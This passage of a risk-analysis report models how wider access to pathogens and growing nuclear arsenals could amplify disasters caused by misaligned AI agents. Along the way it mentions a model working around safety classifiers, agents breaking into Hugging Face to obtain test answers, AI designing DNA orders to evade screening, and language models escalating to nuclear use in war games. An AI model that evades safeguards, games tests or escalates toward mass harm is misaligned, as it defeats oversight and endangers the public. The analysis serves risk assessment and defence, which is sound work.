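If *m* stays at 1, the expected number is 0.0003. AI systems cause incidents at a constant rate of one a year in both cases, but the process as a whole is unstable because severities keep rising.

By the thirtieth year *m* has reached 20, and two-thirds of the expected million-death incidents fall in the last ten years. An estimate that assumed today's conditions throughout would be about six times too low, while one that used the final *m* for the whole period would be about three times too high. If the danger from AI passes within the first five years, the growth in *m* adds only 30% to the expected number of incidents.

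### Counting by pathway

A multiplier such as *m* is convenient, but it is hard to connect to evidence. No experiment measures how many times deadlier AI failures become when pathogens are easier to obtain. The pathway form divides that question into parts that researchers can investigate separately:

yearly disaster rate = λ × (*q*₁*s*₁ + *q*₂*s*₂ + …)

Each term represents one route from an incident to a disaster. In each term, *q* is the route's pathway probability, and *s* is the chance that harm exceeds the chosen threshold if that route is involved.

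With one incident a year and a threshold of a million deaths, some invented values show how it works:

- The AI system's direct harm is part of every incident, so *q* is 1, and *s* is 1 in 100,000.
- A pathogen becomes involved in 1 incident in 1,000, and 2% of those cases pass the threshold.
- A nuclear crisis follows 1 incident in 10,000, and 10% of those pass it.

The three products are 1 in 100,000, 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000, so the disaster rate is 4 in 100,000 a year and the amplification is 4. Wider access to pathogens would raise *q* for the biological route, and a weaker health system would raise *s*. Adding the routes assumes that very few incidents pass the threshold by two routes at once.

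Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, drew flowcharts of this kind for six types of catastrophe and marked where safeguards could interrupt them, but did not assign probabilities or severities. The biological flowchart starts with a malicious person, so it is a poor source for the *q* of a misaligned agent. In the flowchart for sudden loss of control, an AI makes biological weapons itself, but Chin based that flowchart on a work of fiction. Chin also wrote that advances in fields such as biotechnology and robotics may amplify AI risks, but did not model how.

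Sienicki and Sienicki object to formulas that multiply every factor together, because a single zero makes the whole risk zero. But an AI with no direct access to machinery can still do harm through people who act on its output. The pathway form largely avoids this problem because a zero removes only one route. It still requires evidence for each *q* and *s*, and good evidence about one step does not replace evidence about the next.

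### When an AI system chooses its route

Adding the probabilities of separate routes to disaster can exaggerate amplification if the AI system is choosing how to cause harm. A misaligned agent that is set on causing a disaster, judges the odds correctly and makes only one attempt gains only from a route more likely to succeed than its best existing one. Suppose it has one route with a 5% chance of success, and a second opens with a 4% chance. The agent stays with the first, so the chance of disaster is still 5%. Adding the two would give 9%, an apparent amplification of 1.8. If the new route had a 20% chance, the agent would switch, and the amplification would be 4.

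The argument is weaker if the agent can try again. If the attempts have independent 5% and 4% chances of success and there is enough time for both, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8%, which is close to the 9% sum. The argument also does not apply when the harm is accidental. An agent that breaks into computers to meet a purchasing target is not comparing ways to kill people, so each new way for its behaviour to go wrong adds to the danger.

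*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the American research organisation RAND, tests the argument at the most extreme threshold by examining whether AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could succeed (*s* in the pathway form), not whether it would try (*q*).

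They reached a different verdict for each route:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely dispersed.
- Pathogens were a plausible threat, but even one that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could neither rule extinction out nor determine whether it was likely.
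- Geoengineering with very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, although it was unclear to the researchers what part AI would play.

More nuclear weapons could make a biological attack more likely to cause extinction, even though nuclear weapons would fail to cause it on their own. They would add almost nothing to the risk if an AI had to pick only one of these methods, but the report does not assume that it must. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's researchers thought that a capable adversary might combine methods, and that a less lethal pathogen could still cause extinction if nuclear weapons struck the survivors.

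The argument is stronger when the threshold is a million deaths. One pathogen or one nuclear war can easily kill that many people, so an agent that already has a reliable route gains little from another. An analyst therefore needs to set the threshold before deciding whether to add the routes together, take only the best one or model them in combination.

RAND's findings also bear on the cap. The Sociable quotes the report's conclusion that extinction by these routes was implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". If that is right, accidental incidents have a cap somewhat below the world's population, and auxiliary risks can make million-death accidents more common without making extinction possible. But the researchers also note that a collapsed society is more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. An accident that left many survivors could still lead to extinction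 if society never recovered.

### How amplification depends on the AI's capability

An auxiliary risk might matter most for AI systems of intermediate ability, since weak ones can't use the other technology and very strong ones may not need it. These invented probabilities that an incident kills at least a million people illustrate this.

| AI system | Without the other technology | With it | Amplification |
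|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 |
| Moderately capable | 1 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Very strong | 50 in 100 | 60 in 100 | 1.2 |

As in Ord's example of natural pandemics, the case with the highest amplification is not the one with the most added danger. Per 100,000 incidents, the other technology adds 9 disasters for the moderate system and 10,000 for the very strong one.

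*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives some support for the bottom of the scale. It argues that language models may not be enough to give many people access to biological weapons, because most of those who would benefit lack laboratory skills and equipment. A system with the general abilities of a human expert would be different by definition, since groups of very capable people can already do the work. The paper is about people misusing AI, and much stronger models have appeared since, but a misaligned agent without laboratory access would face the same physical obstacle.

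RAND's report suggests a different pattern for extinction. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without humans. An AI that lacked any one of them would fail. A moderately capable system therefore has no chance of causing extinction, even with pathogens, and only a very capable one could use them to do so. For extinction, amplification would peak at a much higher level of ability, if it fell again at all. The report can't show whether amplification peaks at moderate ability for smaller disasters, because it covers only extinction.

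The Existential Risk Observatory disputes this picture of very strong AI in a reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that RAND gave no reason why an advanced system would use only three methods. Such a system, it adds, could first take control, which would require far fewer deaths, and decide humanity's fate later. It cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, before the Netherlands surrendered.

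That ratio leaves out the German army, which had already invaded, so it is weak evidence of how easily an AI without an army could take over. The objection about methods is stronger. If a very strong AI has many ways to win, losing any one technology hardly hinders it, and amplification falls towards 1, as the argument implies. But if it still depends on laboratories, factories and people, as RAND assumes, those technologies remain important however intelligent it becomes.

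Robots could make weaker AI systems less dependent on human helpers too. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". If an AI could operate them, biological and industrial routes to harm might open to it without any increase in its intelligence. Robots would then be an auxiliary risk in their own right, and an analyst who held their number fixed would overestimate the level of ability at which amplification peaks.

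## Estimating the effect of wider access to biological weapons

In the pathway form, the biological route adds λ*qs* to the yearly rate of disasters, where *q* is the chance that a misalignment incident ends in the release of a pathogen and *s* is the chance that a release kills at least a million people. Nearly all the measurements relevant to *q* concern people who use AI, not AI systems that act alone. Researchers can estimate *s* by calculating how epidemics spread, but they have very little data on deliberate releases.

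### Who can do the work

Many plans for preventing biological attacks assume that only a few state programmes and other well-funded institutions can do the most dangerous work. Diffusion is the spread of that ability to more people, firms and automated services. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, distinguishes two ways AI may change the danger. General-purpose models may let more people attempt such work, and specialised design tools may extend what experts can achieve.

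Access to biological weapons is widening partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that scientific protocols are widely available online, that companies sell synthetic DNA, and that customers can outsource laboratory work in parts. NTI's *Risky Business*, a survey of trends by a security non-profit, adds that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, remove the need for years of hands-on training. According to the survey, fully automated research may be possible within a decade.

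These changes help a terrorist and a misaligned agent in different ways. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, biological attacks are rare partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise and resources. A chatbot that teaches laboratory skills could give them some of that expertise. A misaligned agent may already have the knowledge but can't do the physical work itself. Newly trained amateurs help it only if it can recruit one, whereas a laboratory that takes orders over the internet could do the work for it. Estimates of *q* should therefore give more weight to the availability of such services than to the number of skilled people.

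### From an incident to an epidemic

| Stage | How a misaligned agent might act | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It adopts a harmful aim, or pursues a harmless one recklessly | Training, testing and monitoring |
| Knowledge | It draws on published science | Limits on the model's help with biology |
| Materials | It buys through an account or persuades someone to buy | Suppliers who check customers and orders |
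| Skill | It directs staff, a contractor or an automated laboratory | Failed experiments, suspicious staff, checks built into the equipment |
| Release | It relies on people or machines, or causes an accident | Physical containment, people who refuse |
| Spread | It need do nothing more | Immunity, changes in behaviour, a pathogen that spreads poorly |
| Response | It might disrupt communications | Surveillance, treatment, vaccines |

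The stages up to release determine *q*, and spread and response determine *s*. An analyst who counts every suspicious order as biological involvement will get a larger *q* and a smaller *s*. This is harmless as long as the analyst uses the same definition for both.

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the number of steps in an attack protects us. If an attack needs seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. She argues that AI helps a lot with planning, but that most of the remaining steps are physical.

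The 50% chance of success at each step is illustrative, and the result is sensitive to it. If AI raised two of the seven steps to 90%, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.8% to 2.5%. That is still low, as Olvera says, but amplification is measured as a ratio, and the chance has tripled. Repeated attempts have a larger effect. With three independent tries at every step, each with a 50% chance, the chance of completing all seven is 39%. Real attempts would succeed less often, because whatever caused the first failure will often cause the third, and a series of unusual orders may alert a supplier.

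### How delay changes severity

A chemical leak in a building with 200 people can kill at most 200, however late help arrives, but a pathogen that spreads from person to person can also kill people who were never in the building. If cases double every *d* days, delaying the response by *D* days multiplies them by 2^(*D*/*d*). For example, if cases double every 5 days, a 20-day delay allows four more doublings, or 16 times as many cases.

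If every response came 20 days later, every growing outbreak would be 16 times as large, which is a change of scale. But delays vary, and that affects the tail. Suppose that an outbreak has reached 1,000 cases when doctors recognise it, and that the further wait before anyone stops its growth is random, with an average of θ days and a probability exp(−*t*/θ) of lasting longer than *t*. To reach *z* cases, the outbreak must keep growing for *d* × log₂(*z*/1,000) days. The chance that it does is

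P(cases > *z*) = (1,000/*z*)^α, where α = *d*/(θ ln 2)

This is the Pareto distribution again, and the speed of the response now sets the tail exponent. If the disease kills 1% of those infected, a million deaths means 100 million cases. With a doubling time of 5 days, the results are:

| Average delay θ | Tail exponent α | Chance of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1.44 | 1 in 16 million |
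| 10 days | 0.72 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 20 days | 0.36 | 1 in 64 |

Doubling the average delay from 10 days to 20 makes a million deaths about 64 times as likely. The model's estimate is too high, because frightened people stay at home and the number of people left to infect shrinks. The figures also apply only to outbreaks that take off. If each case infects 0.8 others on average, 100 initial cases lead to about 500 in total before the outbreak dies out. If only one release in ten takes off, *s* is a tenth of the figure in the table.

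The death toll from a single disease can vary widely. Transformer cites an estimate that smallpox killed between five and eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. In 1763 a British commander, Jeffery Amherst, plotted to spread smallpox among Native Americans with infected blankets. About a hundred died of the disease in the Ohio Country that year, and historians can't tell how many of those deaths his plan caused.

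### The laboratory trial and its critics

Most of the evidence about AI and biological weapons concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI help than without it. In an early RAND test, published in 2024, teams planned attacks on paper. Plans made with language models were not significantly more viable than those made with the internet alone. That result is now mostly of historical interest. At the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 meeting, one participant complained that the research then shaping policy had used models created in 2022.

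Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments were too reassuring because they assumed that building a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people are supposed to gain only through practice. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb, and reported that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. The models could therefore describe the steps, but this doesn't show how often a beginner could follow them. The bomber's case doesn't show this either, since it is a single example, chosen because he succeeded.

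Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and set them tasks that together modelled how a virus is made. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used the models.

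Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

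Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so anything from a modest hindrance to considerable help is plausible. Using the same model, they estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for completing a sequence of three tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is much lower than the 2.9 obtained by cubing the ratio for a typical task. People with AI did get further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

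Participants received the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not measure how hard these are to obtain. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models and better tools may help more.

Researchers still dispute why AI helped so little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records. The notebooks showed that in one task only 29 people in the AI group had used an approach that could have worked, not the 56 that the original coding suggested. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the manual stage was as high as 41%, not 21%. The lower rate had made manual skill look like the main obstacle, but bad advice from the models explained many of the failures. The paper reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

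That makes the trial less reassuring about current AI. A new trial might still not find a large effect, because, as the authors concede, people who chose the wrong approach might also have failed at the lab work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this, since five beginners completed the core tasks using only the internet, without AI. But those tasks covered a small part of what a weapon would require.

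### People with AI and AI alone

Uplift in people does not measure what a misaligned agent could do alone, and could overstate or understate it. In written tests, models often score higher alone than people do when using them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, but that the models often did better by themselves. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports average scores on a virology troubleshooting test of 22% for leading experts, 28% for beginners with AI and 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone.

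In physical work, however, the participants in Hong's trial had an advantage over an AI agent. They had hands, a laboratory and permission to be there, while an agent has to obtain all of these through other people or machines. To measure *q* more directly, researchers could give an agent a budget and a harmless biological goal, then record how far it got using ordinary suppliers and automated laboratories, and who noticed.

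### What forecasters expect

Nobody can run an experiment on epidemics, so the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts for its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute found that an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025.

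The institute later used Hong's trial to check its forecasters' accuracy. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were further off than superforecasters. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

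Parry and colleagues also asked how a different trial result would change the estimated risk. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, so risk would grow roughly as the square root of uplift. This is the best available link between laboratory skill and epidemics, but both risk figures are opinions. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

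None of these percentages is a value of *q*, since most human-caused epidemics, whether accidental or deliberate, would involve no misaligned AI. Their ratios are more useful, because they suggest how much the risk might rise if access became easier. The largest is the fivefold increase from 0.3% to 1.5%.

### What developers' thresholds mean

AI developers assess the risk of misuse themselves before they release a model. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons.

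Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published with the model in September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but judges that it has not reached CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch.

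The CB-1 finding is a precaution under uncertainty, and the ratings behind it are rough measurements. Biologists' median rating of the model's uplift was 2 out of 4. Of three chemistry experts, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

The card covers misaligned AI under a separate threat model, so neither threshold measures how likely an agent is to turn to biological weapons on its own. The mistakes it describes are still relevant to *q*, because users who knew the subject caught errors that others carried forward, and an agent working without an expert would have nobody to catch them. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the year's cybersecurity incidents.

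### What lowers the effect

The experts in the 2025 forecasting study thought that two measures could together remove about 90% of the added risk. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against users who trick them into giving forbidden answers, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

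Filters on a model's answers exist mainly to stop human misuse, and a misaligned agent would test them differently. They also do not always cover every use of the model. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a gap of about eleven months in the filters on the company's exchanges with contractors. An agent may also get around a filter itself. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to finish a user's task.

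Deterrence may not work on an AI agent. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. In that analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state programme. An AI agent that doesn't care about punishment is more like the lone attacker, so defences that physically block it matter most.

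Screening by DNA suppliers is the clearest example, because it works whether the customer is a person or a machine. It was still incomplete in 2026. In January, the Federation of American Scientists listed stronger screening among its policy options and described American requirements tied to research funding, which do little about a buyer who uses private money. Anthropic tests whether its models can design orders that escape screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens, although the company doubts that the test predicts real success.

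Surveillance reduces *s* by shortening the delay. Natural microbes have set off false alarms in BioWatch, an American programme that monitors the air in cities. If such a system gave one false alarm a month and a real release happened once a century, there would be 1,200 false alarms for each real one, and officials would learn to wait for confirmation. In the example above, the outbreak doubles every five days they wait. The US Department of Defense has announced a project to improve surveillance with AI, but SFist reported in April that the government had scaled back some biodefence funding and left important posts empty.

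Vaccines help most when they exist before an outbreak begins. If a new vaccine took 100 days to arrive and cases doubled every 5 days, it would come after 20 doublings, a millionfold increase that no real outbreak could sustain. If other measures lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, cases would grow only 32-fold in the same period. A vaccine for a new disease therefore depends on older measures to slow the spread until it arrives.

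AI could speed up defence as well as attack. In an exercise for Anthropic, five biologists working with AI experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. The plans were for protecting crops, and a plan reduces *s* only once someone can make and distribute what it calls for.

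### Ranges for *q* and *s*

The analyst has to correct the count of incidents before choosing a value for *q*, because the baseline includes only those that would kill at least ten people without the auxiliary risk. An agent that quietly buys biological services might kill nobody until the release, so the analyst needs a separate λ for this route, counting misalignment incidents of every size. If there are ten such incidents for each one in the baseline, the same *q* produces ten times as many releases.

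For simplicity, the ranges below assume one incident a year on either count.

| Input | Basis | Range to try |
|---|---|---|
| *q* before access widens | None; invented | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Increase in *q* from wider access | Expert judgement about human-caused epidemics | 1 to 5 times |
| *s*, for a million deaths | Epidemic arithmetic with invented delays | 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 64 |

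The low value of *s* assumes that the delay averages 10 days and that one release in ten leads to sustained spread. The high value assumes that the delay averages 20 days and that every release leads to sustained spread.

As before, the AI directly causes more than a million deaths in 1 in 100,000 incidents. At the top of the ranges for *q* and *s*, the biological route adds about 1.6 in 100,000 before access widens and 7.9 after it increases fivefold. The total rises from 2.6 to 8.9 in 100,000, an amplification of about 3.4. At the bottom of those ranges, even a fivefold increase in access leaves the amplification indistinguishable from 1.

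Observation will not narrow the range for *q* soon. With *s* at 1 in 64, harm through the biological route equals the direct harm when *q* is about 1 in 1,600. An analyst would need to see about 4,800 independent incidents without a release to rule out a *q* that high with 95% confidence. The agent incidents of 2026 number in the dozens, and most come from cybersecurity tests in which the agents had no reason to involve a laboratory.

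In this calculation the amplification can never exceed the increase in *q*, so a fivefold increase caps it at 5. But the fivefold figure comes from forecasts about people, and the increase for an AI agent could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because part of the forecast increase may come from more people making the attempt, which would not make an agent more likely to succeed. It could be larger if physical work is the only thing that stops an agent, because an automated laboratory that accepts its orders could then raise *q* a hundredfold while hardly changing what a human beginner can do.

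## Estimating the effect of more nuclear-armed states and weapons

A misaligned agent could contribute to a nuclear war without controlling a weapon, whereas it would have to get hold of a pathogen to start an epidemic. Nine governments already have nuclear weapons, and an AI failure could lead one of them to fire by mistake. This risk adds a separate term, λ*qs*, to the yearly rate of disasters, where *q* is now the chance that a misalignment incident leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and *s* is the chance that this use kills at least a million people.

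### Five quantities behind "proliferation"

"Proliferation" can mean that more countries acquire nuclear weapons or that existing arsenals grow. Neither meaning covers how quickly the weapons could be fired or how well they are guarded. The table separates five quantities. Its figures are for January 2026 and come from *World nuclear forces* (2026), Kristensen and Korda's chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish research institute.

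| Quantity | Position in January 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armed states | Nine | *q*: more rivalries, and more command systems that can fail |
| Warheads | About 12,187, with 9,745 in military stockpiles and 4,012 of those deployed | *s*, and the number of deaths beyond a million |
| Alert level | 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert | *q*: less time to correct a mistake |
| Security of weapons and materials | No single measure | *q*, through theft |
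| AI in warning and command | Probably support work for the most part | *q* |

The number of warheads has little effect on *s* once a state can destroy several cities. An arsenal of 10,000 is hardly more likely than one of 5,000 to kill a million people, but it can kill many more than a million. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world's military stockpiles hold about 130 more warheads than they estimated a year earlier, partly because they reassessed Russia's stockpile. Russia and the United States hold about 83% of these warheads, so a new nuclear state with a few dozen would barely change the total, though it could change *q* substantially.

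Higher alert levels can raise *q* even if no state or warhead is added. Suppose that officers need six minutes on average to recognise a false warning, with a probability exp(−*t*/6) of needing more than *t* minutes. Then 3.6% of false warnings are still uncorrected when leaders must decide if they have 20 minutes, and 26% if they have only 8. Kristensen and Korda note that missiles on submarines close to another country can reach it much faster than land-based ones. They also cite American assessments that China is developing the ability to launch its missiles before incoming ones land.

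Theft of a nuclear weapon is probably the least likely way for a misalignment incident to cause a nuclear explosion, because an AI agent would need people to move and use the weapon. A single weapon would often kill fewer than a million people. But nuclear security does fail. In 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country, and nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for about 36 hours.

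The extent of AI use in warning and command is the hardest of the five to observe. Kristensen and Korda assume that governments use AI mainly to predict maintenance needs, run training simulators and monitor forces, and have kept it out of targeting and crisis advice. But they stress how secret these systems are.

### After New START

Until 5 February 2026, the New START treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). Its expiry left the two arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades (Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump did not take up the offer (Arms Control Association's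 *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would still observe the limits as long as the United States did (PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*).

The most immediate loss was information, because SIPRI's researchers used to rely on the two countries' treaty declarations and now have only estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that even before the expiry, an American compliance report concluded that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The analyst should therefore widen the range for deployed warheads before raising the central figure. That figure may rise later, because military planners who can't verify a rival's numbers tend to assume the worst.

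On 19 November 2026, the Chinese, Russian and American leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the wording modest and non-committal. It considers advance notice of missile launches one of the more feasible next steps. Such notice would lower *q* without reducing the number of warheads.

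### From nine states to twelve

Among *n* nuclear-armed states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could fight each other. Nine states make 36 pairs and twelve make 66, so if every pair were equally dangerous, three new nuclear states would raise the risk of nuclear war by 83%.

Most pairs are not dangerous, however. Britain and France agreed in 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and nobody expects them to fire at each other. To use invented numbers, if seven of the 36 pairs are dangerous and each of the three new states adds one dangerous pair, the count rises from seven to ten, or by 43%. But if each new rivalry is five times as dangerous as an old one, because the new arsenals are easier to destroy and their crews have less experience, the risk rises to (7 + 15)/7, or 3.1 times its former level. Counting pairs also leaves out allies. Pakistan signed a defence pact with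 Saudi Arabia in September 2025, and Pakistan's defence minister suggested that the country would make its nuclear capabilities available. This could draw Pakistan into new disputes without adding a nuclear-armed state.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the danger might even fall as more states acquired nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that wars start when leaders think they can win with bearable losses. In his view, nuclear weapons make the possible destruction so obvious that even reckless leaders become careful, and a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack if some of it would survive. He expected new nuclear states to learn the same caution as the old ones.

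Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that military organisations, not leaders, handle the weapons, and that these organisations follow routines, hide mistakes and sometimes favour striking first. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and triggered a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed aircraft. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

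India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but they kept it limited, so each side of the debate can cite it as evidence. Sagan's argument is more relevant to misaligned AI, because even a leader who is terrified of retaliation can receive a false warning. The caution Waltz expects would also help, because it would make that leader want to check the warning.

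If Waltz is right, the analyst also has to count the conventional wars that nuclear weapons prevent. Suppose that 2 in every 100,000 AI incidents start a conventional war that kills a million people if there are no nuclear weapons, and that 1 in 100,000 starts a nuclear war that kills 20 million if there are. The weapons then halve the rate of disasters that kill at least a million people, but raise expected deaths tenfold.

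### From an AI failure to a nuclear weapon

| Route | Technical barriers | Human barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to leaders | Limits on where AI is installed, separate sources of analysis | Advisers who disagree, leaders who distrust the advice |
| False or corrupted warning | Two independent kinds of sensor, access to the raw data | Officers who doubt the alarm |
| Intrusion misread as preparation for attack | Separate networks for nuclear forces, records of what the intruder did | Direct contact between governments |
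| Deliberate provocation | Codes that authenticate orders | Launch procedures that need several people, contact with the other side |

Official promises cover AI advice less than other routes to harm. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach a decision-maker, who may have only minutes to question them. Such advice is misaligned if, for example, it favours escalation when the users want to contain a crisis.

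False warnings happened long before modern AI. On 9 November 1979 a training program sent a simulated Soviet attack to the live computers of the American air defence command. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false reports of missiles. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message never reached the operators.

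People caught the error each time, but four successes are weak evidence that they always will. Even if each such alarm had a 53% chance of causing a launch, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the four did.

Russia and the United States require two independent methods to detect an attack before they authorise retaliation, and Kristensen and Korda think that China is building a similar system. If satellites and radars each reported a false attack once a year, and each error lasted ten minutes, independent errors would overlap about once in 26,000 years. If the same AI program filtered both sets of data, and one false alarm in a thousand came from this program and appeared on both, a double false alarm would occur about once in a thousand years. A second AI system that checked the raw data separately could lower the risk again, so the risk depends more on the system's design than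 on whether it contains AI.

An intrusion can be dangerous even if the intruder has no interest in weapons. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently only trying to get test answers, but investigators had to study thousands of recorded actions to learn this. A government that finds an intruder in its warning network during a crisis may have to guess within minutes whether a rival is trying to disable its forces. The United States and Russia run nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock, and on 11 September 2001 the United States used them to reassure the Kremlin that American forces were not preparing to attack Russia. China has no equivalent centre and, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations, barely any risk reduction agreements with the United States. The same intrusion could therefore have a higher *q* between Washington and Beijing than between Washington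 and Moscow.

Deliberate provocation requires the most of the AI system. It would have to want a war, deceive people on at least one side and keep them from checking what they believe with the other side. A system that could do all this might not need a nuclear war to achieve its goals.

The Federation of American Scientists' report *Converging Risks* (May 2026) uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, funded the report. It warns that AI can raise all three factors at once, for example by shortening the time available to respond. It also notes that if people lose control of a powerful AI system, weak oversight (a vulnerability) has produced the threat. An analyst who scores weak oversight highly as both a threat and a vulnerability, then multiplies the scores, counts it twice.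 For nuclear-adjacent systems, the report recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people and machines work together.

### Language models in simulated crises

The only experiments on these routes concern advice. In an early series of war games, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases an arms race ended with a model using nuclear weapons. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the study.

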